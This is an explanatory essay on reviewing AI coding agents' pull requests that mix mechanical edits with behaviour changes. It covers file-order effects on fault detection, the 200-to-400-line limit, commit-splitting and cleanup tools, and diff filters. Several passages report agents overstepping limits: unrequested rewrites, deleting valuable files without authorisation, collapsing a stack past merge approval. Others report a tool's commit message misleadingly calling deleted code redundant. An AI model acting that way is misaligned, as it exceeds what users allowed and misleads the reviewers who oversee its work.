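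GitHub and most other review tools list changed files alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. Reviewers may therefore be fresher when they reach a fault in `Account.java` than one in `Validator.java`. To test whether file order matters, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, had 106 participants, most of them software developers, review the same five Java files, each 44 to 63 lines long. Participants weren't told that two of the files contained planted faults. The researchers randomly assigned one faulty file to appear first and the other last.

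One fault, which Fregnan and colleagues call the corner case, was in a discount calculation. According to the documentation, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 receive 10% off, but the code tested whether the level was greater than 2, so customers at level 2 got no discount. The other fault was a missing `break`, the instruction that ends one branch of a Java `switch` statement. Without it, the code charged the British rate for a parcel to the United Kingdom, then applied the rule for all remaining countries, which doubled the charge.

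| Fault | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The paper summarises the first row as a 64% reduction in the odds of finding the corner case when it was in the last file. The detection rate fell by a smaller proportion, because odds are the chance of finding a fault divided by the chance of missing it. For example, a detection rate of 60% corresponds to odds of 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. Lowering those odds by 64% leaves 0.54, which corresponds to a detection rate of 0.54 ÷ 1.54, or about 35%. That is still a large loss from changing only the order of the files.

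Fregnan and colleagues report that position had no effect on whether reviewers caught the missing `break`. But the detection rate was nine percentage points lower when the fault was in the last file, and the sample was too small to tell whether a drop of that size was real or due to chance. They suggest that reviewers recognise the missing `break` more easily because it is a familiar pattern, while the corner case requires them to compare the code with its documentation. One participant who missed the corner case admitted they hadn't read the documentation carefully enough. The explanation is sensible, and it would make the `getTokenList()` edit the kind more vulnerable to position. However, a reanalysis in Shape of Code's *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* found no significant difference between the two faults.

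The same reanalysis found that placing a fault in the first file helped reviewers find it about as much as three extra years of Java experience did. But position and experience together explained almost none of the variation in which reviewers found which faults. Reviewers differ greatly for reasons nobody measured, so position can shift the average across many reviews and still be a poor guide to whether a particular person will notice a particular fault.

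Reviewers are unlikely to notice the effect of a file's position. After seeing the faults, 77 of the 106 participants said that position had not influenced whether they found the corner case. Yet the first file was on their screens for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1.

Baum and colleagues tested a more ambitious form of reordering, based on their proposal that a review tool should place related pieces of code together, such as a method and the calls to it, and introduce information before the reviewer needs it. For their two larger changes, they compared arrangements that followed these principles with arrangements that broke them. The median reviewer found 10.1 faults an hour when the arrangement followed the principles and 7.0 when it broke them. Better grouping may well help, but individual results varied so much that the difference could easily be chance. The researchers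 had calculated that they needed at least 60 participants, and only 50 finished.

Records from real projects also suggest that files near the top get more attention. *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues, 2023) examined 9,475 reviews of IntelliJ IDEA, a commercial programming tool, and found slightly fewer comments on later files, with a correlation of −0.12. Fregnan and colleagues found a somewhat stronger correlation, −0.20, in open-source Java projects. But comment counts don't show whether reviewers missed more faults in the later files.

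In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) looked for a link between a file's position and faults that got past review. They used 330,343 merged pull requests from 182 open-source projects, and counted a file as faulty if the next pull request to touch it included a bug fix to that file. By this measure, 56.7% of files in first position were faulty, compared with 61.5% in thirtieth position.

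This is weak evidence despite the large sample. The researchers identified bug fixes from words such as "fix" and "error" in the descriptions of saved changes, and did not check whether a fix repaired anything that the previous pull request had introduced. A file that developers often change could therefore count as faulty many times. Position is also correlated with size, because only a pull request with at least 30 files has a thirtieth file. The experiment by Fregnan and colleagues is much smaller but more convincing, because the code stayed the same and only the order changed.

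### The 200-to-400-line limit

Teams that want manageable reviews often limit them to 200 to 400 lines. The figure comes from a study that ended in 2006, described in AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*. Over ten months, 50 developers at Cisco reviewed every change to a conferencing product, in 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. Smart Bear Software, which analysed the data and also sold the review tool Cisco used, concluded that 200 lines was a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum. The average review was 1,280 lines long, although a few very large ones may have inflated that figure.

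The conclusion is based on defect density, the number of defects that reviewers found per thousand lines. Density was high in short reviews and fell sharply above 200 lines. Smart Bear treated this as a fall in effectiveness, but nobody had planted the defects or knew how many there were, so the share that reviewers caught is unknown.

The difference between detection rate and defect density is especially important for noisy changes, because harmless lines lower the density even if the reviewer misses nothing. Suppose a 10,000-line rename contains one fault and the reviewer finds it. The detection rate is 100%, but the density is 0.1 defects found per thousand lines, which would look like a very poor review.

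*Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* (Conley, 2009) gives more details from the book chapter behind the limit. Smart Bear didn't trust the defect records in its own database, so it counted defects by reading the discussions in 300 randomly chosen reviews. Reviewers had found no defects in 61% of them. Across reviews of all sizes, they found defects at a roughly constant rate per hour.

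That constant rate can by itself produce most of the well-known fall in defect density as changes get longer. At 15 defects an hour, which the chapter gives as typical, a reviewer finds seven or eight in half an hour. That is about 38 per thousand lines in a 200-line change, but only 7.5 per thousand in a 1,000-line change. If the longer change has as many faults per line, the reviewer has missed far more of them, so the worry about large reviews is reasonable. But the density falls smoothly, with no threshold at 200 or 400 lines. A team could equally conclude that reviewers should spend longer on long changes.

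The study also counted any code change prompted by the review as a defect, including clearer names and better comments. Mäntylä and Lassenius, in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified more than 750 defects from industrial and student reviews and found that 75% did not affect the software's visible behaviour. If the mix at Cisco was similar, the limit mostly reflects how often reviewers suggested readability improvements, and only partly how often they caught behaviour changes.

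In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, the author had added explanatory notes for the reviewer, and these reviews found hardly any defects. Smart Bear examined a sample and concluded that authors had found their own mistakes while writing the notes. Conley suspects that the notes made reviewers passive. Nobody can tell which is right without knowing how many defects remained in the code. If Conley is right, the fluent summaries that coding agents supply could make reviewers more likely to only check that the code matches the summary.

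Rahman and colleagues found a different pattern. By their measure, more than 60% of files from pull requests with two or three files were faulty, compared with 35.1% for pull requests with ten files and more than 59% for those with over 20. They suggest that a very small change may lack the context a reviewer needs. Their measure is weak, so these results are hard to rely on, and they warn against adopting ten files as a target.

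Keeping reviews short is still good advice, and the experiment with swapped arguments supports it better than the Cisco study does. But staying within the limit doesn't make a change safe to approve. People reviewing about 100 lines in the arcade-game experiment found 44% of the faults across both groups, and those reviewing roughly 250 lines in the five-file experiment found 48%. A limit on lines also applies regardless of their content. The invented pull request, with 396 lines of renaming and four that alter behaviour, is exactly 400 lines long, so it would pass.

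### Whether noise itself hides behaviour changes

The case against noise is more specific than the case against long diffs. It depends on three claims: reviewers give each line less attention as a diff grows, they miss more faults when they are less attentive, and mechanical edits use up attention even though they are harmless. If all three are true, a behaviour change is easier to miss among mechanical edits than on its own.

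There is good evidence that reviewers pay less attention as a change gets longer. Reviewers of jEdit went through the long refactoring about five times as fast as the small feature, and reviewers of the five Java files spent less time on the last one. In the records that Rahman and colleagues analysed, each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that any given file received a comment by 8.7%. Over ten additional files, that compounds to a reduction of about 60%.

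The link between attention and missed faults is also fairly well supported, though less directly. In the jEdit experiment, people who took longer found more faults, but careful people may both take longer and be better at finding faults. The effect of file position is stronger evidence because reviewers were randomly assigned to see the corner case last. However, this effect was found for one fault in one short change, and given the result for the missing `break`, it is unclear how far it extends to faults that reviewers recognise on sight.

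The weakest part of the argument is the claim that mechanical edits use up attention the same way other code does. A reviewer who recognises a rename may skim hundreds of lines of it and reach the one unusual line with plenty of attention left. Repetition might even make that line stand out. But after 300 harmless lines, the reviewer could come to expect that the next will be harmless too, and an edit such as `return Arrays.asList(tokens);` doesn't look unusual in a diff full of small tidying changes.

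None of these experiments isolates the effect of noise. The longer jEdit changes contained more faults as well as more lines, and nobody varied the proportion of lines that altered behaviour. The arcade-game experiment combined a refactoring with a new feature, and detection was no worse when they were tangled, but there was so little code that not much noise was present to hide a fault. Tao and Kim came closest in one respect. For two of their changes, they asked students to describe a repeated edit and say whether any line departed from it, much as a reviewer of a large rename has to do. However, they combined the answers with those to other questions, and the changes had fewer than 100 changed lines.

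A direct test would give randomly chosen reviewers the same faulty edit alone, among 40 lines of renaming, or among 400 lines of it. Another group would see the edit among 400 lines of new code, to separate the effect of mechanical edits from that of length. The test would also need many reviews with no fault, because people can miss faults simply when they are rare. The small feature in the jEdit experiment had a fault for every ten lines, whereas a reviewer at work may read harmless changes for days.

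## Keeping different kinds of change apart before review

A team can give its reviewers less noise even though nobody has measured how well harmless edits hide harmful ones. It can limit what a coding agent changes, have the agent deliver mechanical and behaviour changes as separate commits, or split the change after the agent has finished. It makes sense to try these in that order, because an edit the agent never makes needs no review, while splitting a finished change means working out what each edit was for.

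### Limiting what the agent may touch

The easiest way to limit an agent's edits is to add a sentence to its instructions. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short Python functions and asked language models to fix them. The smallest correct repair never touched more than two lines, but the models often rewrote much more. In one case, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60 when changing one line would have passed the same tests.

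The researchers then added a request to "keep as much of the original code as possible". They measured excess editing as roughly the fraction of a function's words and symbols that a model changed beyond the smallest repair. Average excess editing fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and the share of functions that passed their tests rose by 2.3 percentage points.

Instructions to keep changes small look less effective on whole projects. Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *Refine After Generation*, compared 28 existing repair systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects. Successful patches were on average 209% larger than the developers' own fixes when the system had an explicit instruction of this kind, and 191% larger when it had none. The systems differed in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the instruction has no effect, but it suggests that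 a team shouldn't rely on the instruction alone.

Demanding the smallest possible change could also discourage an agent from writing tests. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, examined 6,728 successful patches by 18 models on the same benchmark. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did, but 61% of the extra edits were to tests. When the researchers planted small bugs in a sample of the patched code, the agents' tests caught 68% of them, while the existing tests in the same files caught 46%. A sensible limit on the size of a change therefore covers the program's own code and still allows for added tests.

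Goel and colleagues also undid each block of program code separately and reran the benchmark's tests. On average, 11% of an agent's blocks could be undone without changing the results. Further checks found that 89% of these blocks still changed behaviour, for instance by raising or suppressing an error on inputs that the tests didn't cover. About 14% of the blocks in developers' patches were also unneeded by this measure, so it partly reflects gaps in the tests. But a reviewer can't skim an agent's surplus code on the assumption that it does nothing.

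Firmer limits restrict which files an agent may edit or make it ask before continuing. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave agents ordinary jobs, such as tidying a folder, in which they could overstep by deleting something valuable. Claude Code never overstepped when the request spelled out what the user had authorised, but it overstepped in 17.1% of the same scenarios when the researchers removed only that statement. OpenHands, a framework that asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs depending on the model, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for three more permissive products.

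Those experiments concern actions such as deleting files, so they are only indirect evidence about unrequested refactoring. Asking for permission also interrupts people, and limits set in advance may exclude a file that the correct fix has to change. A list of permitted files also would not have prevented the `getTokenList()` edit if the agent was already renaming a variable in that file.

AI reviewers need the same limits as the agents they review. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a feature request that an agent had completed in 24 lines. When the agent worked with an AI reviewer and an AI critic, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called the `read()` method separately. The critic didn't reject the question as out of scope, and the agent added a new method and removed an existing setting. The resulting 32-line patch failed the benchmark's hidden tests.

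### Separate commits and stacked pull requests

When a task needs both a refactoring and a behaviour change, Tian and colleagues advise people who use agents to confirm that the functional fix is correct before starting any refactoring. An agent that commits each part as it finishes can also record the reason for an edit while that reason is still in its context.

Separate commits help only if the reviewer opens them one at a time. The combined diff of the invented pull request still shows all 400 lines. A stack avoids this by giving each part its own pull request, built on the one before. Stacks require more waiting and maintenance, because the author may have to update every later part after correcting an early one.

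The separation can also be lost before the changes reach the main code. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes twelve weeks of agent-driven development at Bashi AI, a financial technology startup where Manji is the technical lead. An agent once combined a stack of changes into a single large change in under a minute. The company required approval for merges into its main and production code, but not for merges between the working copies that made up the stack. Approving the parts therefore doesn't replace checking the version that reaches the main code.

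For the pull request that renames a variable and also edits `getTokenList()`, a team could give its agent this instruction:

> Rename the variable everywhere and commit the rename alone. Don't simplify, move or reformat code in that commit. If you think a method should be simplified, first commit tests for what its documentation promises to callers, then simplify it in another commit. If two edits only work together, keep them in one commit and explain why.

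The agent's commit plan might then look like this:

| Commit | Contents | What the reviewer checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The rename (396 changed lines) | Each edit replaces the old name with the new one and does nothing else |
| 2 | Tests for `getTokenList()` | The tests match the promise of an "independent modifiable list" and pass on the existing code |
| 3 | The simplified `getTokenList()` (4 changed lines) | The tests from commit 2 still pass |

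Commit 3 fails testing. One test raises an exception when it adds an entry to the list. Another replaces an entry and detects a change in the tokenizer's output. The agent has to repair or abandon the edit before a reviewer looks at it.

The plan would be much weaker without commit 2, because `return Arrays.asList(tokens);` looks just as tidy in its own commit. The tests are also only as good as the documentation, and many methods have no documentation.

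Splitting could even make matters worse if reviewers trust the labels. Ayub and colleagues describe the real edit to Apache Commons Text as a refactoring commit, and warn that commit messages are often unreliable because developers may mention only the main changes they intended. A reviewer who skips everything labelled "refactoring" would miss the faulty line, which they might have noticed in a mixed diff. Reviewers should treat the label as a claim that behaviour stayed the same, and check that claim.

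### Splitting a finished change

When a large, mixed change has already arrived, software can divide it into commits, but a division that makes sense to a reader may leave the program broken after some of the commits. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents RucTangle, a tool built to prevent this.

They illustrate the problem with a patch containing three edits. Edit A changes the logging level, which controls how much detail the program records about its activity. Edits B and C switch the program's storage from an option called `local` to the database `sqlite`. B replaces `local` with `sqlite` in a table of available options, and C does the same in the default setting. The program looks up the default in the table as soon as it loads.

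| Version | Options in the table | Default | Does the program load? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before B and C | `local` | `local` | Yes |
| After B only | `sqlite` | `local` | No |
| After C only | `local` | `sqlite` | No |
| After both | `sqlite` | `sqlite` | Yes |

B and C have to share a commit because neither order works. A doesn't involve the lookup, so it can have its own commit. A tool that split the patch at every separate block of changed lines would get this wrong, even though its final version would be identical to the original patch.

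RucTangle has a language model group the edits by purpose, put the groups in order and write a message for each. Ordinary software then confirms that every edit belongs to exactly one commit. It applies the commits in turn and, after each one, checks that the standard Python testing tool can find and load the project's tests. If the check fails, RucTangle first tries another order. If that doesn't help, it gives the model the error message and has it regroup the edits, up to twice. As a last resort, RucTangle merges the failing commit with the ones after it, one at a time, until the check passes.

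Jiang and colleagues tested RucTangle, which splits a patch into an ordered series of commits, on 131 patches written by an agent using Claude Opus 4.6. The median patch changed seven files and added 350 lines. In every series RucTangle produced, the code loaded after each commit. With four other methods, between 20.6% and 37.4% of the series contained at least one broken version.

The perfect score is partly due to the design, since merging enough commits will remove any broken intermediate version. However, RucTangle merged fewer than 1% of patches into a single commit, and its median history had eight commits. The process took an average of 4.6 minutes per patch.

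Checking that a program loads is a weak test, because a program can load and still give wrong answers. RucTangle is also designed to preserve any faults in the original patch. The `getTokenList()` edit wouldn't stop a program from loading, so this kind of check wouldn't detect it.

### Who benefits from the split

When each version runs, developers can search the history for the commit that introduced a fault. The `git bisect` tool tests a version near the middle, discards the half that can't contain the fault, and repeats. With eight commits, it needs about three tests.

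To test whether this helps with repairs, Jiang and colleagues created an evaluation called TangleEval. They collected 453 agent patches that had broken previously passing tests, then asked agents running other models to repair them. A repair counted as successful if it fixed all the target tests without breaking others. When the agents had RucTangle's history and the search result, their success rate rose from 26.9% to 31.3% with Qwen3-Coder-Next and from 30.8% to 36.0% with Nemotron.

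On a smaller sample of 150 patches, two of four other models improved, one stayed the same and GPT-6-Luna fell slightly, from 50.0% to 48.7%. With the history, GPT-6-Luna fixed the original failures more often but also broke other tests more often.

Splitting may not account for all of the gains. RucTangle's histories came with a suspect commit already identified, while the histories from competing tools, which produced smaller improvements, did not. When the researchers merged RucTangle's histories into about half as many commits, Nemotron's success rate on the 150-patch sample fell from 34.9% to 31.8%. This suggests that finer commits help, although merging also made the suspect commit larger and combined its message with others.

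These tests involved repair agents, not human reviewers. This matters because a repair agent starts with a failing test, so it knows that something is wrong and can check whether it has fixed it. Someone reviewing the `getTokenList()` edit would have had no such warning. Jiang and colleagues say that the value of these histories for human review has yet to be evaluated. When di Biase and colleagues split a change by hand, they found that people did not catch more faults.

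The messages that a splitting tool writes can also mislead. In one project, poethepoet, an agent broke eight tests by deleting code that added line breaks to the program's help text. RucTangle isolated the deletion correctly but wrote in its message that the line breaks were "redundant" because other code already handled them. In one repair attempt, a repair agent found the deleted code and proposed restoring it, but then kept returning to the message and questioning whether the tests were wrong. It reached its step limit without changing anything. A second attempt with the same message eventually restored the code. A human reviewer with no failing tests would have even less reason to doubt the message.

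### Removing edits that nobody requested

RucTangle keeps all the edits and only reorganises them. RefUntangle, built by Tian and colleagues, instead tries to remove unnecessary refactoring. It first uses RefactoringMiner to list the refactorings in a patch. A language model then judges whether the fix needs each one and whether the agent carried it out safely.

| The model's judgment | Action |
|---|---|
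| Necessary and safe | Keep |
| Necessary but unsafe | Repair |
| Unnecessary, whether safe or not | Remove |

The model then rewrites the patch according to these decisions. In the Google Gson example described earlier, RefUntangle removed the unrelated test code and kept the fix. The repaired patch compiled and passed all the project's tests.

Averaged over two language models, the share of patches that compiled rose from 19.3% to 38.3%. It reached 47.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 29.6% with DeepSeek-V3.2. Far fewer patches resolved their issue, 16 of 370 with Gemini and 6 of 476 with DeepSeek. The researchers excluded patches that had already resolved their issue, so the results don't measure how often RefUntangle would damage a patch that already worked.

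Under these rules, what happens to the `getTokenList()` edit depends on the task. If the task was only to rename a variable, the edit is unnecessary, and RefUntangle should remove it even if the model doesn't detect the fault. If the task was to simplify the code, the edit is part of the job, so RefUntangle can catch the fault only if the model detects that the new list is unsafe.

Goel and colleagues measured how much this kind of cleanup can damage successful patches. They compared two methods. One asked the agent to justify each part of its own diff, and the other mechanically undid a block of code whenever the available tests still passed without it.

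| Method | Unneeded code removed | Removals that were correct | Patches that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent justifies its own edits | 35.5% | 65.7% | 98.2% |
| Undo whatever the tests don't need | 67.3% | 46.3% | 89.1% |

The test-based method removed more surplus code but broke about one patch in nine. Most of its mistakes involved code for behaviour that neither the agent's tests nor the project's own tests covered. It also worked on only 2,495 of the patches, because the others lacked suitable tests. It would probably have undone the `getTokenList()` edit if the tests compared only the list's contents, but it would also undo a valuable fix that no test covered.

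Luo and colleagues found a more severe loss when they used an untangling tool called Atomizer to extract only the essential fix from each patch. For patches from the agent SWE-agent, this reduced the number of resolved issues by 217, because the extracted code was often missing something the fix needed. Their own tool, RECAP, uses a model trained to rewrite long patches as shorter ones. Across four repair systems, it reduced the average patch from 242% larger than the developers' fix to 4% larger, with little or no loss of resolved issues. In its most cautious mode, RECAP runs the tests and restores the original patch if the shorter one fails.

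Any tool that removes or rewrites code produces a new change, so cleanup has to come before human approval.

### Small changes with a large combined effect

A team can split changes so finely that nobody reads the whole piece of work. At Bloomberg, a system called Pomona uses agents to continuously make small improvements to code. *Pomona* (2026) describes instructions to aim for about ten lines of diff per pull request and to split anything larger. A person can read ten lines closely, but a 500-line piece of work would become 50 pull requests, which different people might approve on different days.

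Even two small changes that are harmless separately can cause a bug when combined. Suppose one agent makes the `getTokenList()` edit in a company's private copy of the library, after checking that no existing code modifies the returned list. A second agent, working from the earlier version, writes a feature that fetches the list and replaces an entry, which is safe there because the list is an independent copy. Each reviewer sees a short diff that works on the code its author started from. Once the team merges both, the new feature silently changes the tokenizer's output.

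Automated checks can have the same blind spot if they examine one commit at a time. *An Empirical Study on the Impact of Change Granularity in Refactoring Detection* (2026) points out that developers may spread a single refactoring over several commits, while detection tools look for refactorings within individual commits. A behaviour change can also be spread across commits that each look like routine restructuring.

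One possible remedy is to show reviewers the whole system. In *Rasoi*, Sahni (2026) tested an experimental tool that draws a map of a program's structure after each agent edit and marks what the agent added, modified or removed. The maps helped developers notice unexpected restructuring and see whether changes had stayed within scope. But they show only the parts of a program and how they connect, so they probably wouldn't reveal that a method now returns a view of an array instead of a copy.

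A more direct remedy is to make one person responsible for the whole series. That person reads each smaller diff and also a combined diff from before the first change to after the last. The combined diff leaves out edits that later commits reversed and shows related edits from different pull requests together. However, if the series includes a lot of renaming or reformatting, the combined diff also brings back most of the noise that splitting was meant to remove.

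## Filtering mechanical edits out of the diff

A review tool can reduce noise without anyone changing the code, by detecting mechanical edits and showing less of them. This helps with the combined diff of a long series of changes, or with a change too tangled to split. The danger is that the tool may hide an edit that alters behaviour, causing reviewers to miss it.

The methods range from ignoring spaces to recognising whole refactorings. The table compares them on an invented pull request to one Java file, containing the faulty `getTokenList()` edit and four harmless ones. It adds the methods one at a time and shows how many changed lines, excluding blank ones, a reviewer who trusts the filtering still has to read.

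| Edit | Ordinary diff | Ignore whitespace | Detect moved lines | Compare syntax trees | Recognise refactorings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-indent a five-line method | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move a six-line method down the file | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Break one long statement over two lines | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Rename a variable used on three lines | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Simplify `getTokenList()` | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 or 0 |
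| Total | 35 | 25 | 13 | 10 | 4 or 0 |

The filters up to the syntax-tree comparison raise the signal share from 11% (4 of 35 lines) to 40% (4 of 10). Filtering out recognised refactorings could raise it to 100%, but could also hide the fault completely if the filter classifies the simplification as harmless.

### Ignoring whitespace and detecting moves

Git, the version control program most teams use, compares files by default with the Myers algorithm, which minimizes the number of deleted and inserted lines. The result doesn't always match how the author made the change, so Git offers three alternative algorithms. *BDiff* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier comparison in which one of these alternatives, Histogram, described code changes better than Myers. Switching algorithms is safe because each one still shows every difference, but it removes little noise.

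Git's `-w` option treats two lines as equal if they differ only in spaces and tabs. It works on any text file, and it can safely hide indentation in Java because the compiler ignores it. In Python, however, indentation determines which statements belong to a condition. Suppose an online shop runs this code:

```
if paid:
    ship_order()
    send_receipt()
```

In Python, if an edit removes the four spaces that put `send_receipt()` inside a payment check, the program sends receipts to customers who haven't paid. `git diff -w` ignores whitespace, so it doesn't show this change. YAML configuration files carry the same risk. Even in Java, `-w` can hide a change inside quoted text, because it treats `"red green"` and `"redgreen"` as equal.

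Git can also mark moved code by colouring blocks of text that appear in both the deleted and the added lines. Lu and colleagues' tool, BDiff, also detects copied blocks and small edits inside moved or copied blocks. It starts from Git's line diff, lists the possible pairings between old and new lines and blocks, and chooses the combination that gives the shortest description of the change. For one commit to Black, a Python code formatter, Git displayed 4 deleted lines and 13 added ones. The developer had moved a three-line block inside an `if` condition and copied it into an alternative branch.

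BDiff treats a change in a block's indentation as a move, so it would show a re-indented Python block that `-w` hides. It doesn't report single-line moves, because they produce too many false matches. A line such as `return null;` may occur dozens of times in one file, and a deleted copy may be unrelated to an added one.

Move detection can make a harmful reordering look harmless. Moving a whole method within a Java class rarely matters. But suppose an author moves the lines that check a user's permission below the lines that delete a file. The text of each line is unchanged, but the program now deletes the file before checking the user's permission. A reviewer who takes the accurate label "moved" to mean "harmless" will miss the fault.

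### Comparing syntax trees

A syntax tree is the structure a parser builds from a program, leaving out most of the layout. An `if` statement becomes a node with its condition and body below it. Comparing trees therefore removes changes to line breaks and spacing from the diff but keeps changes to indentation that has meaning. In the shop example, `send_receipt()` is inside the `if` branch in the old tree and outside it in the new one, so the comparison shows the edit that `-w` hides.

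GumTree, an influential tool of this kind, first works down from the top of the two trees, pairing large branches that are identical in both versions. It then works up from the bottom, pairing nodes that have enough matching material below them. From the nodes that remain unpaired, or whose value or place has changed, GumTree produces a list of operations called an edit script. *Understanding Code Change with Micro-Changes* (Chen, Lanza and Hayashi, 2024) describes the four types of operation.

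| Operation | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Insert | Adds a new node under an existing one | A condition gains `&& inStock` |
| Delete | Removes a node | A call to `log()` disappears |
| Update | Keeps a node's type but changes its value | `limit` becomes `maximum` |
| Move | Puts a node and everything below it in another place | A statement moves inside an `if` |

A line diff can make a small change look large. Chen and colleagues show a commit to HikariCP, a Java library that manages database connections, in which nearly 40 lines appear changed. The developer had moved a piece of code and reversed one condition. The reversed condition is on a single line, which is the line a reviewer most needs to check.

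A syntax-tree diff can still describe a change wrongly. GumTree matches each node with at most one other, compares one pair of files at a time and uses no language-specific rules. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis (2024) found that these restrictions produce misleading displays. In a commit to Buck, a build tool, a developer moved almost all of the body of `getAllPaths()` into a new method, `getAllPathsWork()`, and had the old method call it. GumTree showed this as a rename of `getAllPaths()` because that gave the shortest edit script.

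Such errors are fairly common. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis cite a study by Fan and colleagues that found inaccurate pairings in 20% to 29% of the file revisions GumTree compared, and similar rates for two related tools. The edit script still accounts for every difference between the trees, so a wrong pairing doesn't remove anything from the diff. It becomes dangerous when another part of the review tool hides everything that looks like a rename.

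These tools also need a parser for each programming language. Lu and colleagues point out that the analysis can fail because modern projects often mix several languages and the languages keep changing. This helps explain why most review tools still compare lines.

### Recognising refactorings

In the invented pull request, the renamed variable still takes up six lines after the syntax-tree comparison, because GumTree reports a separate update for each use of the name. A refactoring detector can combine them into one entry, such as "variable `limit` renamed to `maximum`".

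Tian and colleagues counted refactorings in agents' patches with RefactoringMiner, which first pairs classes, methods and fields whose signatures (names and types) are unchanged. It then finds the best matches among the remaining methods by comparing their statements, first within each class and later between classes, so it can recognise a method that was both moved and renamed. Two statements match if replacing parts of one, such as a variable name, makes it identical to the other. The tool infers refactorings from these replacements.

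Alikhanifard and Tsantalis extended RefactoringMiner to produce syntax-tree diffs that cover all the files in a commit. For the commit to Buck, RefactoringMiner's edit script is longer than GumTree's but correctly shows that the developer extracted a method, so the shortest edit script is not always the easiest to review.

RefactoringMiner is very accurate at detecting refactorings, the task it was designed for. *Agentic Refactoring* (2025) reports an F-score of 99.5%, which combines precision (the share of reported refactorings that are real) with recall (the share of real refactorings that the tool reports). In the same paper, RefactoringMiner found at least one refactoring in 5,789 of 14,998 Java commits by AI agents (39%), which gives an idea of how often such a filter would have something to remove.

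Coverage of other languages is less complete. RefDiff recognises 13 kinds of refactoring and supports Java, JavaScript, C and Go. On 3,248 real Java refactorings, it had 96% precision and 80% recall, so it left about a fifth of them as ordinary edits. For Python, Kamei, Ubayashi and colleagues built PyRef, which detects refactorings of methods.

Detecting a rename also doesn't identify all the lines it affects. Chen and colleagues found that RefactoringMiner 3.0.4 reported where a developer had renamed a field but not the conditions elsewhere that used the new name, so they had to add a step that linked each updated name to the rename. The zero for the renamed variable in the table depends on the filter including a step like this.

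RAID, a browser extension, uses RefDiff to detect refactorings and marks them in GitHub's diff. An "R" button beside each refactoring opens a window showing the old and new code side by side. If a method has moved, the window highlights only the lines that also changed. In a trial reported in *RAID* (Brito and Valente, 2021), the median number of changed lines displayed fell from 14.5 to 2 for moved code and from 113 to 55 for code extracted into a new function.

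### Why a refactoring label is not enough

An edit can match a form that a detector recognises and still change how the program behaves. RefactoringMiner's documentation lists 106 types of change, including removing a parameter, changing a variable's type, changing which errors a method can throw, and removing Java's `synchronized` keyword from a method. That keyword prevents two threads from running the method on the same object at the same time, so removing it can allow them to corrupt shared data. A filter that hid every type on the list would hide edits like these.

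*How Much Can a Behavior-Preserving Changeset Be Decomposed into Refactoring Operations?* (2025) excludes adding and removing parameters from its refactorings because neither preserves behaviour on its own. It also found that RefactoringMiner could account for only 33.9% of the behaviour-preserving changes it examined. A filter based on recognised refactorings can therefore hide edits that change behaviour and still leave most of the harmless ones visible.

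Even a genuine refactoring can contain another edit. A study by Negara and colleagues, cited by Alikhanifard and Tsantalis, reported that developers edited or further refactored 46% of refactored program elements in the same commit. RAID's window is useful because it shows what else changed in a moved method. A filter that reduced the method to the word "moved" would hide those other changes.

The `getTokenList()` edit shows that matching code does not guarantee the same behaviour. Under RefactoringMiner's rule, `return list;` could match `return Arrays.asList(tokens);`, because replacing the variable with the method call makes the two statements identical. The match would establish that one line replaced the other, but not that both return an independent list. Ayub and colleagues describe the edit as inlining a variable, which normally means replacing the variable with the expression assigned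 to it. A filter that accepted this description and hid inlined variables would hide the entire edit from the reviewer.

PurityChecker, an extension of RefactoringMiner, tries to separate pure refactorings from those that include other changes. For each refactoring that RefactoringMiner finds, it identifies which of the original statements were moved, changed or replaced, and checks these changes against a fixed set of rules. It handles nine types of refactoring and examines only the syntax of the code. To reject the `getTokenList()` edit for its effect on callers, a tool would need the information that `Arrays.asList` returns a view of the array, which isn't in the edit's syntax.

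Measurements of PurityChecker's accuracy vary widely. *SWE-Refactor* (2026) reports an average precision of 95% and a recall of 88% for identifying pure refactorings of methods. When Ayub and colleagues ran it on their 183 Java commits, it gave no result for 119 of them (65.03%). It was correct on 38 of the other 64, which is 59% of the commits it judged and 20.77% of the total.

The two tests measured different things. A single pure refactoring of a method is easier to judge than a whole commit, which may combine it with other edits, and Ayub and colleagues deliberately looked for commits that mixed refactorings with behaviour changes. A filter for pull requests has to handle whole commits. PurityChecker returns no result for most of them, which is at least safe if the review tool then displays the code.

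### Using a language model as the filter

Lu and colleagues concluded that language models were unreliable at producing a diff from two versions of a file, and too slow for practical use. They tested models alongside conventional tools on 2,997 real changes to Python, Java and XML files, and ten people rated the quality of the results. BDiff took an average of 0.085 seconds per comparison.

Models have improved a great deal since that 2025 test, but a conventional diff program still has the important advantage that it calculates its output from the two files, so a correct program can't leave out a changed line. A model writes its answer as new text and can omit or alter a line without any error message. On test cases with known edits, BDiff reproduced the full edit script 82.4% of the time, but its mistakes are mainly in how it groups and names the edits.

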